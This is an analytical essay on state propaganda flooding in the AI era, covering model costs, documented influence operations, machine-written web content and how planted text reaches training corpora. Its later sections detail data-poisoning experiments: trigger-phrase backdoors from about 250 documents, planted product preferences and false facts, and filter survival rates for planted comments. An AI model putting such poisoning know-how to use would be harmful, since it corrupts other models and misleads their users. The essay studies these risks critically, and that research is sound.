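Eady and colleagues (2023) conducted one of the few studies to link exposure with attitudes, looking at Russia's Twitter campaign before the 2016 US election. According to Talgatova's summary, they found limited evidence that seeing the Russian accounts' posts changed Americans' political attitudes or behaviour. The campaign may have reached many people and still had little effect on them. A government flooding its own citizens might have more effect, because the Russian campaign targeted foreigners who had plenty of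 other news.

Talgatova also describes several experiments and other studies from 2025. Trinh and Truong found that propaganda against protests discouraged people from taking part by making the government look strong, which agrees with Huang's experiment in China. Deng found that stories discrediting foreign democracies made people resent those countries but did little or nothing to improve their view of their own government. Yang and Zhu found that conflicting propaganda during a crisis can reduce trust, which is a failure if the government wants to be believed, but not necessarily if it wants to spread doubt.

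These studies concern what the messages say, but flooding is supposed to work through quantity. To test that directly, researchers could show people the same genuine report in feeds with different amounts of cheerful or irrelevant material, then check who noticed the report, who believed it and who wanted to act on it. Comparing real days with more and less flooding is a poor substitute, because governments flood when they expect trouble. The days with the most flooding will therefore often have the most unrest, even if the flooding helps reduce it.

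## What have generative models changed?

Language models have made text almost free to produce. They can also reword it, translate it and reply to people who respond. One Russian-linked website more than doubled its output after it started using a model. There is much less evidence that AI has helped flooding campaigns reach more people, since a shortage of text seldom limited them. Programs that collect training data aren't limited by attention or time as readers are, so the extra text may affect models more than people.

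### The price of a thousand articles

Suppose a propagandist wants 1,000 articles of 500 words each. The investment firm BOND quotes OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so those 500,000 words come to about 667,000 tokens. The technology site Live in the Future lists early-2026 prices for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

| Writer | Rate | Cost of 1,000 articles |
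|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.40 per million tokens | $0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | $14 per million tokens | $9.33 |
| Paid writer | 5 cents a word (assumed) | $25,000 |

Even at one cent a word, the paid writer would cost $5,000. The model prices leave out the cost of processing any source articles and of any hidden reasoning, which could make the total several times higher. But costs were similarly low in practice for *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of machine-written websites. It used eight models to write about 15 new pages for each of 1,172 sites on a budget of $300, or less than two cents a page.

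The cost of a given level of AI performance is still falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that it falls 13-fold a year. The rate slows from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about fivefold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall rate lower, at five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover maths, science and games rather than writing, so the rate for propaganda may differ.

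Which estimate is right hardly matters, because few propagandists would change their plans if $9.33 became 72 cents next year. Other costs now matter more, such as buying accounts and getting past spam filters. At its height, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is only two or three items per person a week, including memes and short comments, which suggests the staff spent much of their time on something other than writing.

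Checking the text also costs money. A reader called Mira commented under Roodman and Bye's article that the price of finished work includes retries and a person to approve it, and probably falls much more slowly. Flooders can often publish without checking, so they can save more than most customers.

### Rewording and translation

Older campaigns often posted the same text many times, which made them easy to find. Software can detect near-identical texts by splitting them into overlapping runs of a few words and counting the runs they share. Waight and colleagues used this general approach to find scripted newspaper articles in China.

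A model can reword every copy of a message. "Officials say the plant is safe for nearby families" might become "The authorities insist that people living close to the factory face no danger." The two sentences make the same claim but share only the word "the", so duplicate detection based on wording would miss the connection.

Rewording may also affect readers. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* compares AI-reworded messages with "CopyPasta" campaigns, which repeat one message verbatim and exploit the illusory truth effect. Fifty posts that would look like spam if they were identical may look like the views of fifty people who agree if each is worded differently. If so, rewording would be most useful to a campaign that wants to exaggerate public support.

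Translation used to require people who knew the language. A model can now turn one article into dozens of versions for different countries, at about the same price per word as writing the original. This helps a government more with flooding foreign audiences than with flooding its own citizens, whose language its staff already speak.

### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

The best evidence from a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles word for word from other sites, chiefly the Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The date is clear because the copying stopped that day and one of the new articles included a notice that GPT-3 had generated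 it. Other articles contained notes from the model about the slant it had been told to take, such as cynicism about NATO, so evidently nobody was checking them carefully.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site before and after the change, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the change, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline. Including the slow months would have made the increase look larger. They acknowledge that other things about the operation, such as its staff or budget, may have changed at the same time.

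The range of topics also seems to have widened, but the main measure of this is weaker than it looks. The researchers used software to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores about 0.69 if the logarithms are natural. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues call this "almost twice" the earlier figure, although it is an increase of 55%. The measure also describes how far each article mixes topics, which is different from how many topics the site covers. A site could add a hundred new subjects and still score 0 if every article kept to one.

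The change in sources is better evidence. Before it used AI, the site relied on a few outlets that already had the slant it wanted. Afterwards it could take stories from Fox News, or Russian-language articles from state media, and have the model translate them or change their tone. It also used the model to score articles for importance, probably to help choose which to run.

The researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers agree more with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from. The operation therefore published more without any clear loss of quality. The survey tested articles one at a time, so it doesn't show whether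 publishing 2.4 times as many persuaded more people.

DC Weekly ran most of its articles to make itself look like a real newspaper, so that people would believe the dozen or so invented stories it also published. One claimed that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. This single story spread, rather than the flood of AI articles, though the articles may have helped by making the site look real.

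### What AI companies have caught

AI companies can see what propagandists ask their models to do. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to two operations (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names at about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operation also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these got few likes, views or replies. It seems to have reached more people by placing articles in real publications than by posting comments in bulk.

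The Russian operation worked in Latin America through a fake research centre. Much of its output was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. According to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026), they also used it to report to their bosses. AI can therefore make it easier to impress superiors, which was already a possible motive for some of the bots and paid posts in Russia and China.

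OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Its earlier reports that year are similar. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake Israeli think tank that published an index ranking countries' "sovereignty" in Russia's favour. The campaign apparently reached only small audiences. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, covers accounts probably run from China. One group wrote comments blaming AI data centres for rising electricity prices, which added to a genuine debate Americans were already having.

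OpenAI sees only its own users, so these reports leave out propagandists who download an open-weight model and run it where no company can monitor them. The most careful operations, and those that need the most text, have good reasons to do that.

For *Generative Propaganda*, a different study from Wack's, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who make or counter political content in Taiwan and India. The interviews also suggest that AI mainly saves labour, and the researchers found that attention to deceptive deepfakes had overshadowed this more ordinary benefit.

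### Accounts that hold conversations

An account run by a language model can post replies that argue, express sympathy and refer to what someone said last week, which makes it harder to recognise as fake than an account that only posts copied text. The McCourt School of Public Policy's interview describes older fake accounts as spammy and prone to misusing slang, and "more responsive fake personas" as something AI may make possible.

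The Chinese company GoLaxy claims to have built something of this kind. A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. In 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University released *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive of the company's internal documents. The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates online personas, according to a summary by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that the company had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

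The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell but weaker evidence of what its system could do, because a company describing its product to officials has reason to exaggerate. The Vanderbilt researchers say GoLaxy ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, but nobody has shown how many people these reached or whether they changed any minds. Defense One (2025) adds that there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company.

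*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes GoLaxy as one of several for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad. C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered costs enough for many more firms to offer such services.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, warns of large groups of AI personas that work together, imitate how people behave in groups and adapt to the responses they get. This is mostly a forecast, and the paper calls the swarms' eventual impact "not predetermined". The operations that OpenAI caught in 2026 instead relied on fake institutions, invented journalists and batches of comments.

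Large numbers of chatbots that argue endlessly could wear down critics or make everyone suspicious of strangers online. But arguing keeps people's attention on the subject, so it may be of little use to a government that wants to change the subject, as China usually did with its fabricated posts.

### How much of the web do machines write?

Machines now write a substantial part of the web, though estimates of how much differ.

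| Study | What it counted | Machine-written share | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages in Common Crawl, July 2026 | 10% | Not corrected |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages in Common Crawl, August 2026 | 24% | Corrected by language and type of site |
| He and Govindan | English sites in Common Crawl, January to July 2026 | 20.9% | Flags 0.12% of human-written sites, misses about 2% of machine-written ones |
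| He and Govindan | English sites in Bing results for how-to searches, 2025 | 13.6% | Same method |

The Pew estimate comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), and the highest estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Both include pages that people wrote and AI then edited. Pew's figure also includes many old pages that are still online. *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026) reports a share of more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

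Detectors make two kinds of error, and both distort the total. If a detector flags a share q of all pages, catches a share s of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human-written ones, the true machine-written share is:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages as machine-written. If it catches 60% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, the true share of machine-written pages is about 15%. If it catches 95% but wrongly flags 5%, the true share is under 6%. These error rates are invented, but real ones vary a lot. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, a widely used detector, caught only 15% of machine-written text in a test on languages other than English, so they used it only on English pages. They estimated error rates separately for different kinds of page, partly by running their detectors on pages from before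 2022, when almost nothing was machine-written.

He and Govindan also used Binoculars, but judged whole sites by combining its scores for 15 pages. This works because occasional mistakes on single pages tend to cancel out. Judging pages individually, Binoculars caught 87% of those on machine-written sites. The combined method missed 2% of machine-written sites in testing, but those sites mostly used older models. Binoculars often misses text from the newest models, so He and Govindan treat their totals as minimums.

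Pew and Visokay's team both used a detector called Open Pangram on pages collected a month apart from the same archive, but Pew found AI text in 10% of pages and Visokay's team found it in 24%. Pew counted only English pages, where AI text is more common, so language doesn't explain its lower figure. The correction for errors probably explains some of the gap. The definitions may also contribute, since Pew looked for substantial editing and Visokay's team counted any page that a model had revised. The safest conclusion is that between a tenth and a quarter of pages contain a noticeable amount of AI text, and that the share is growing.

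Very little of this machine-written text is likely to be propaganda. He and Govindan found that machine-written sites were more likely than others to sell goods and services, and seemed to make their money from one-time visitors. But commercial text can bury a report just as well as political text can, as escort adverts did during the 2022 protests in China.

### Was there ever a shortage?

In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that the internet already held far more misleading material than anyone could read, and that most people saw little of it because they got their news from familiar sources. The minority who wanted such material could already find plenty. On this view, demand limits misinformation, so making it easier to produce should change little.

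Much of the evidence since then fits their argument. The Iranian comments and the fake Israeli think tank found few readers. Music streaming is a rare case with figures for both supply and demand. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, faked to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, real listening to AI tracks makes up less than 0.5% of all streams.

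The comparison is not quite fair, because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which partly explains their small audience. The uploads are also all new, while people stream music from every decade, and most new songs by human musicians probably find few listeners too. A small share of streams can still involve many people. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that according to Deezer's internal data, 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users think they have none.

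People's attention is limited, which is a strong objection to the idea that making text cheaper to produce will persuade more people. It is a weaker objection to flooding, which relies on that limit. The noise still has to appear where people are already looking, and ranking usually, but not always, prevents that. When He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, about two-thirds returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top 20 results. Searches for news about a scandal might return fewer such sites, since established newspapers compete for those results, or more if few outlets dare to cover it.

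### When the reader is a crawler

A crawler, the program that collects pages for an archive such as Common Crawl, does not judge the quality of pages, and there is little reason for it to stop after ten items. Crawlers and other bots account for a growing share of web traffic. The internet company Cloudflare reported in June 2026 that bot traffic had overtaken human traffic, as the Japanese blogger kaztaira (2026) notes in *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査*.

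Crawlers also collect many pages that few people visit. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six groups by PageRank, which estimates how much time someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most prominent group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% in the least prominent, which is mostly small businesses and personal sites. The two lowest groups held about 70% of the pages the researchers counted in Common Crawl and accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since late 2021.

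So a lack of readers does little to keep text out of the archive, and the Pravda network can have its articles collected even though almost nobody reads them. Ordinary quality checks don't reliably remove machine-written text either. When He and Govindan kept only pages that had passed the filter from Dolma, a project that prepares training data, a fifth of the remaining sites were still mostly machine-written. Such filters look for faults that language models rarely produce, such as repeated lines and too few common words.

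Developers can still remove duplicates, choose trusted sites or give some sources more weight, and a page in the archive may never reach a model. Chatbots that search the web take only a few results at a time, so pages from a flood have to rank highly to reach them, just as they do to reach people.

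## How much flooded text reaches a training corpus, and how much changes a model?

Most pages a crawler collects never reach a model. For Olmo 3, a language model whose developers published how they prepared its data, about one in 80 archived web documents ended up in the pretraining mix. Some propaganda still gets through, and experiments show that planted text can change what a model writes. A few hundred documents can teach a model to react to a secret phrase. Similar amounts of text only partly shifted small models' preferences between two companies, and post-training removed most of that shift in the largest of these models.

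### From web page to training data

The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the number of web documents left after each stage.

| Stage | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and text extraction | Page code, menus and other clutter | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | Spam, adult sites, very short or long pages, repetitive pages, languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
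| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies with small differences | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | Long passages that recur, about 14% of the text | 9.7 billion |
| Quality selection and mixing | Low-scoring pages, and some pages on less useful topics | 3.15 billion |

The first figure counts many pages more than once, because it combines 104 Common Crawl releases and the crawler often returns to the same page.

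Text extraction can only keep what is in a page's HTML, the code a website sends to a browser. Some sites send an almost empty page and load the article afterwards with JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the browser. Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, so it archives those pages without their articles.

The rule-based filters look for crude faults, such as too many symbols or common spam phrases. Olmo 3's developers also dropped every document that their software did not identify as English. This step would remove most of a flood in Russian or Chinese, whatever its content.

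Deduplication removes the most text from a flood made of copies. Two-thirds of the documents that passed the filters were exact duplicates. The developers then used a method called MinHash to remove near-identical documents, keeping only the most recent version of each. *LSHBloom* (2024) reports that the developers of GPT-3, Gopher and Llama 3 also used MinHash. Ten thousand copies of one article therefore count roughly once, but ten thousand reworded versions might all survive.

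The Olmo 3 developers noted that heavily copied pages tend to be of slightly higher quality, but they chose to discard that information. A developer who used it to decide which pages to keep would reward anyone who posts the same text in many places.

Next, a program scores each remaining document for quality. The developers trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from question-and-answer text and conversations with chatbots, so it responds to style and can't check facts. They sorted the documents into 24 topics, dropped low-scoring documents and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. They also gave science and software much more weight than those subjects have on the web. A fluent false article with a high score could appear in the data seven times, while a much larger flood of copied articles appears once or not at all.

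### How many planted comments would survive?

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on someone else's web page would reach a corpus like Olmo 3's. The researchers looked for comment sections in 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release, replaced real comments in the archived copies with their own, and ran the altered pages through the filters. The table applies their rates to 10 million crawled pages.

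| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 340,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 244,500 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 70,400 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 28,400 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 13,400 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole process lets through about 0.13%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference in this test because the comments were on different pages.

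Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool, which is 0.067%. The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, most of which the filters remove, while Wikipedia's share is of the documents that remain. Pages with planted comments would therefore make up more than 0.13% of the finished pool. But the comments averaged only 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the average web document in the pool has about 840 tokens, so planted text would make up only a small part of an affected page.

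The estimate also assumes that someone posts on every page with comments. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages (23%) accepted comments without an account. At that rate, if those pages pass the filters as often as the rest, about 3,000 of the 10 million pages would end up in the corpus with a planted comment. Moderators and spam filters would presumably lower the number further, but Graf and colleagues could not measure by how much because, for ethical reasons, they did not post on real websites.

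A comment's content had little effect on whether it survived filtering. A language model revised comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. This makes sense if the filters evaluate whole documents, because a short comment is then kept or removed with the rest of the page.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style. When Graf and colleagues tried this, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore remove most of the gibberish used in some poisoning experiments but leave most ordinary propaganda claims.

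### State propaganda in Common Crawl

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched Common Crawl for known propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) found that Common Crawl contained 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

That is a thousandfold increase, but Common Crawl adds roughly 2 billion pages a month. If the 40,000 pages were kept at the average rate for documents in Olmo 3's data, about 500 would reach the final mix. The rate might be higher, since the pages are English news articles rather than spam, or lower, if many are copies. Olmo 3 itself can include few of them, because its web data stops at the end of 2024.

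To test whether propaganda had reached a model, DFRLab gave Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and let it continue the text. They used the base version, without post-training. Its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles were published, so the audit can't show that any model learned from them. DFRLab still predicts that the articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses".

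In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article promoting a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. This is strong evidence that the text was in Llama's training data, though Meta could have got it from another site that had copied the article. It is weaker evidence of how Llama would respond to a user's question, because a model can reproduce an article when prompted with its first sentence and still identify the story as false when asked about it.

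The researchers could not recover any articles from Reliable Russian News, part of the long-running Russian campaign Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab rightly concludes that being in the archive does not guarantee being in the training data, and Meta's filters may well have removed the site. But the site may still have been in the training data, because a model can learn from a text without memorising it well enough to reproduce it.

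Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media, loads its articles with JavaScript, so the copies of its pages that DFRLab checked in Common Crawl contained no article text. (Graf and colleagues found the same with automated adverts. None of the more than a million advert slots in the archive contained a text advert.) The network's press releases did not rely on JavaScript, and Llama reproduced one, about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War, almost verbatim.

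### What 250 documents can do

The best-known figure in this field, 250 documents, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing ordinary text, then an unusual phrase, then random gibberish.

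With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase while writing normally without it. With 100, none did so reliably. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest models, which had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

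The result concerns a hidden trigger, which differs from a belief in one important way. Suppose that a model simply reproduces the proportions in its training data. If n planted documents continue a phrase in one way and g other documents continue it differently, the probability it gives to the planted continuation is:

p = n/(n + g)

Nobody else uses the trigger phrase, so g is 0 and p is 100% however large the rest of the corpus is. For a claim about the war in Ukraine, there might be 25,000 genuine documents that say something else. With the same 250 planted documents, p would then be about 1%, and a larger corpus would probably contain more genuine documents and push it lower. Real models don't match proportions this closely, and they needed more than 100 planted documents even when g was 0. But the formula shows why a fixed number of documents could be enough to plant a trigger but far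 too few to instill a belief.

The study tested whether a model would write nonsense after a phrase that ordinary users would never type. It did not test how many documents it takes to change what a chatbot says about a subject such as Ukraine. Reports that blur this difference mislead readers. DFRLab's introduction, for example, cites the study as finding that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. Someone who reads that next to a count of 40,000 Pravda articles could easily conclude that the Pravda network has more than enough material to change what chatbots say about Ukraine.

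Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, described the triggers in its summary as simple and the behaviour as low-stakes. It said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a phrase, and this behavior slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how planted text affects a model's handling of ordinary text and found that sensitivity varied with the model's size and how far it was into training. The number 250 is therefore best read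 as a result for one kind of trigger in one range of models.

### False claims without a trigger

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted text could change a model's preferences and factual answers. They pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. The planted text was conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to another, or got a factual comparison wrong, such as whether Texas is larger than California. After post-training, the models still favoured the planted answers more than models trained without them did, including on questions worded differently from those in the training data.

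The researchers compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, which is a more sensitive test than asking a question and reading the reply. They report that effects can persist when only 0.001% of the data is planted, but they tested that rate only with a trigger that produced gibberish, so the finding does not apply to the false beliefs.

For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, a rate of 0.1% would mean 5.9 billion tokens, more than twice as much text as the corpus takes from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues thought such a rate was practical because earlier research had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the original OLMo model's data. Multiplying the two gives nearly 0.3%. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mix, so the same calculation gives about 0.003%, not counting copies of Wikipedia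 articles elsewhere on the web.

Alber and colleagues found an effect at a much lower rate in a study of medical misinformation, published in Nature Medicine in 2025. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8% in response to prompts designed to provoke them, while scores on standard language tests did not change. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, describes this as "a significantly greater risk of medical harm", though the study measured the models' output, not patient outcomes.

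The low rate may not be so surprising, because one token in 100,000 across a whole corpus could still be a large share of its text about a particular drug. If so, a flood would have the most effect on subjects that few other people write about.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, tested how learning false claims affects a model's decisions. They further trained eight existing models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin." In direct tests, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one at least 95.8% of the time. A simple program then chose a country's capital from eight cities, using the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. It chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. A model can thus fail nearly every direct test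 of a fact while most decisions that depend on that fact stay the same.

Their other experiment used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Of the 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 asserted that there had been arrests for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Most of the questions did not mention arson.

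Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure of 183, so a check for the false number would have missed more than half of them. When Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages with the correct figure of 24 and the phrase "arrests for arson", 58% of the models' answers still said the arrests had happened. Passages that mentioned charges instead of arrests produced no such answers, even with the wrong figure. Wording can therefore spread a misleading story even when the numbers are right, which matters because much official propaganda slants accurate facts.

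Later training on true statements did not always undo the damage. In three runs where false statements had replaced the true ones, this training made models prefer the correct capitals in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the card-choosing program was then right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With models that had never seen the false statements, it was right 88.4% of the time after the same training. When models had seen false and true statements side by side, most of the accuracy came back.

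Both experiments concentrated the false text in a short period of extra training. The misleading Facebook passages made up 1.76% of the training text, thousands of times the share that the Pravda network could plausibly reach in a large corpus. The experiments show what can happen after a model learns a claim, but not how likely a model is to learn one from a flood.

### What is left after post-training

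Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data did so slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted comments added to that share.

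| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After post-training, 0.001% planted | After post-training, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the lower rate, the largest base model moved nearly four times as far as the smallest. But the models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same rate the largest trained on 20 times as much planted text as the smallest. Most of the difference disappears when the amounts of planted text are similar. The smallest model moved 9.5 points after about 260,000 planted tokens (a rate of 0.01%), and the largest moved 11.2 points after about 520,000. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data.

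More text had diminishing returns. For the largest model, planting a hundred times as much text raised the shift only from 11.2 to 19.0 points, and nearly all of the increase came from the first tenfold step. Preferences were also easy to shift in this case because the clean models had almost no preference between the companies. A claim that thousands of other pages contradict would probably be harder to plant.

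Post-training removed most of the effect in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 14%, or 2.6 points. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a difference that small could be chance, and the remaining shift did not grow steadily with the amount of planted text. When the researchers planted the comments without labels marking the question and the answer, which is closer to how people write online, the largest model showed no effect after post-training.

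This seems to conflict with Zhang's results, where planted beliefs survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zhang's models saw about twice as many planted tokens as Graf's largest, always as conversations, and the two teams used different post-training data. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and nobody has yet run an experiment to separate them.

It is hard to say what either result means for frontier models, the most capable ones available. The largest model that researchers pretrained from scratch on planted text in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1, already a few generations old, has 405 billion. Commercial developers also do much more post-training than Graf's team, which made two passes over safety and chat examples. If the trend in the table continued, very little of the effect would remain.

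On the other hand, larger models tend to learn more from each example, so the same comments might affect them more. Post-training may also hide a preference rather than erase it. Graf's examples were about general conversation and safety, and presumably contained little about Citroën, yet the models' preference for it shrank. That suggests the training changed how the models answer questions in general, and the association could reappear when they are used in other ways. The leading developers could settle much of this by planting harmless false claims in their own training data and checking for them in the finished model, an idea Zhang and colleagues support.

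### Do models weigh sources or count repetitions?

A person who reads the same claim on fifty unfamiliar websites might still trust one good newspaper over all of them. How much a flood can achieve through volume alone depends on whether a language model also gives more weight to reliable sources.

*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, concludes that whether a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its pretraining data.

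But a model can treat random errors differently from consistent ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these proportions would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave it 59%, a slight preference for the correct solution. When all the errors followed one false rule, the figure was 48.8%, which shows no such preference. Smaller models showed no preference in either case.

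If this carries over from maths to news, a flood of contradictory stories would affect a model less than a flood that repeats one consistent story. China's scripted newspaper articles would then have more effect than Russia's contradictory stories. But it is a large step to draw conclusions about politics from results in arithmetic. Krestnikov also found an exception, a consistent false rule that models did discount, and could not explain why.

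Models can learn which sources to trust if the training data contains evidence about them. *Taken out of context* (2023) trained a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots from two sources that disagreed. The data also included examples of how some of the chatbots behaved, and these matched one source more often than the other. When asked about chatbots it had seen no examples of, the model followed the more reliable source. On the web, most of the evidence about a source is other text, so a large group of sites that agree with one another might come to look reliable.

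Models also respond to sources when the text is in the prompt, as when a chatbot searches the web. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models prefer some kinds of source when two passages conflict, but repeating the claim from the less credible source can reverse the preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two sources and ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the other source influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better.

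In a prompt, the name of the source usually appears next to the claim. Pretraining text often includes less information about the source, because text extraction can remove the site's name along with its menus.

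## Does state control of the media already show in what models say?

State control of the media probably already shows in what models say, at least in some languages. Chatbots from American companies tend to give more favourable answers about China's government when people ask in Chinese than in English. The most likely reason is that the Chinese state shapes so much of the Chinese text they learn from.

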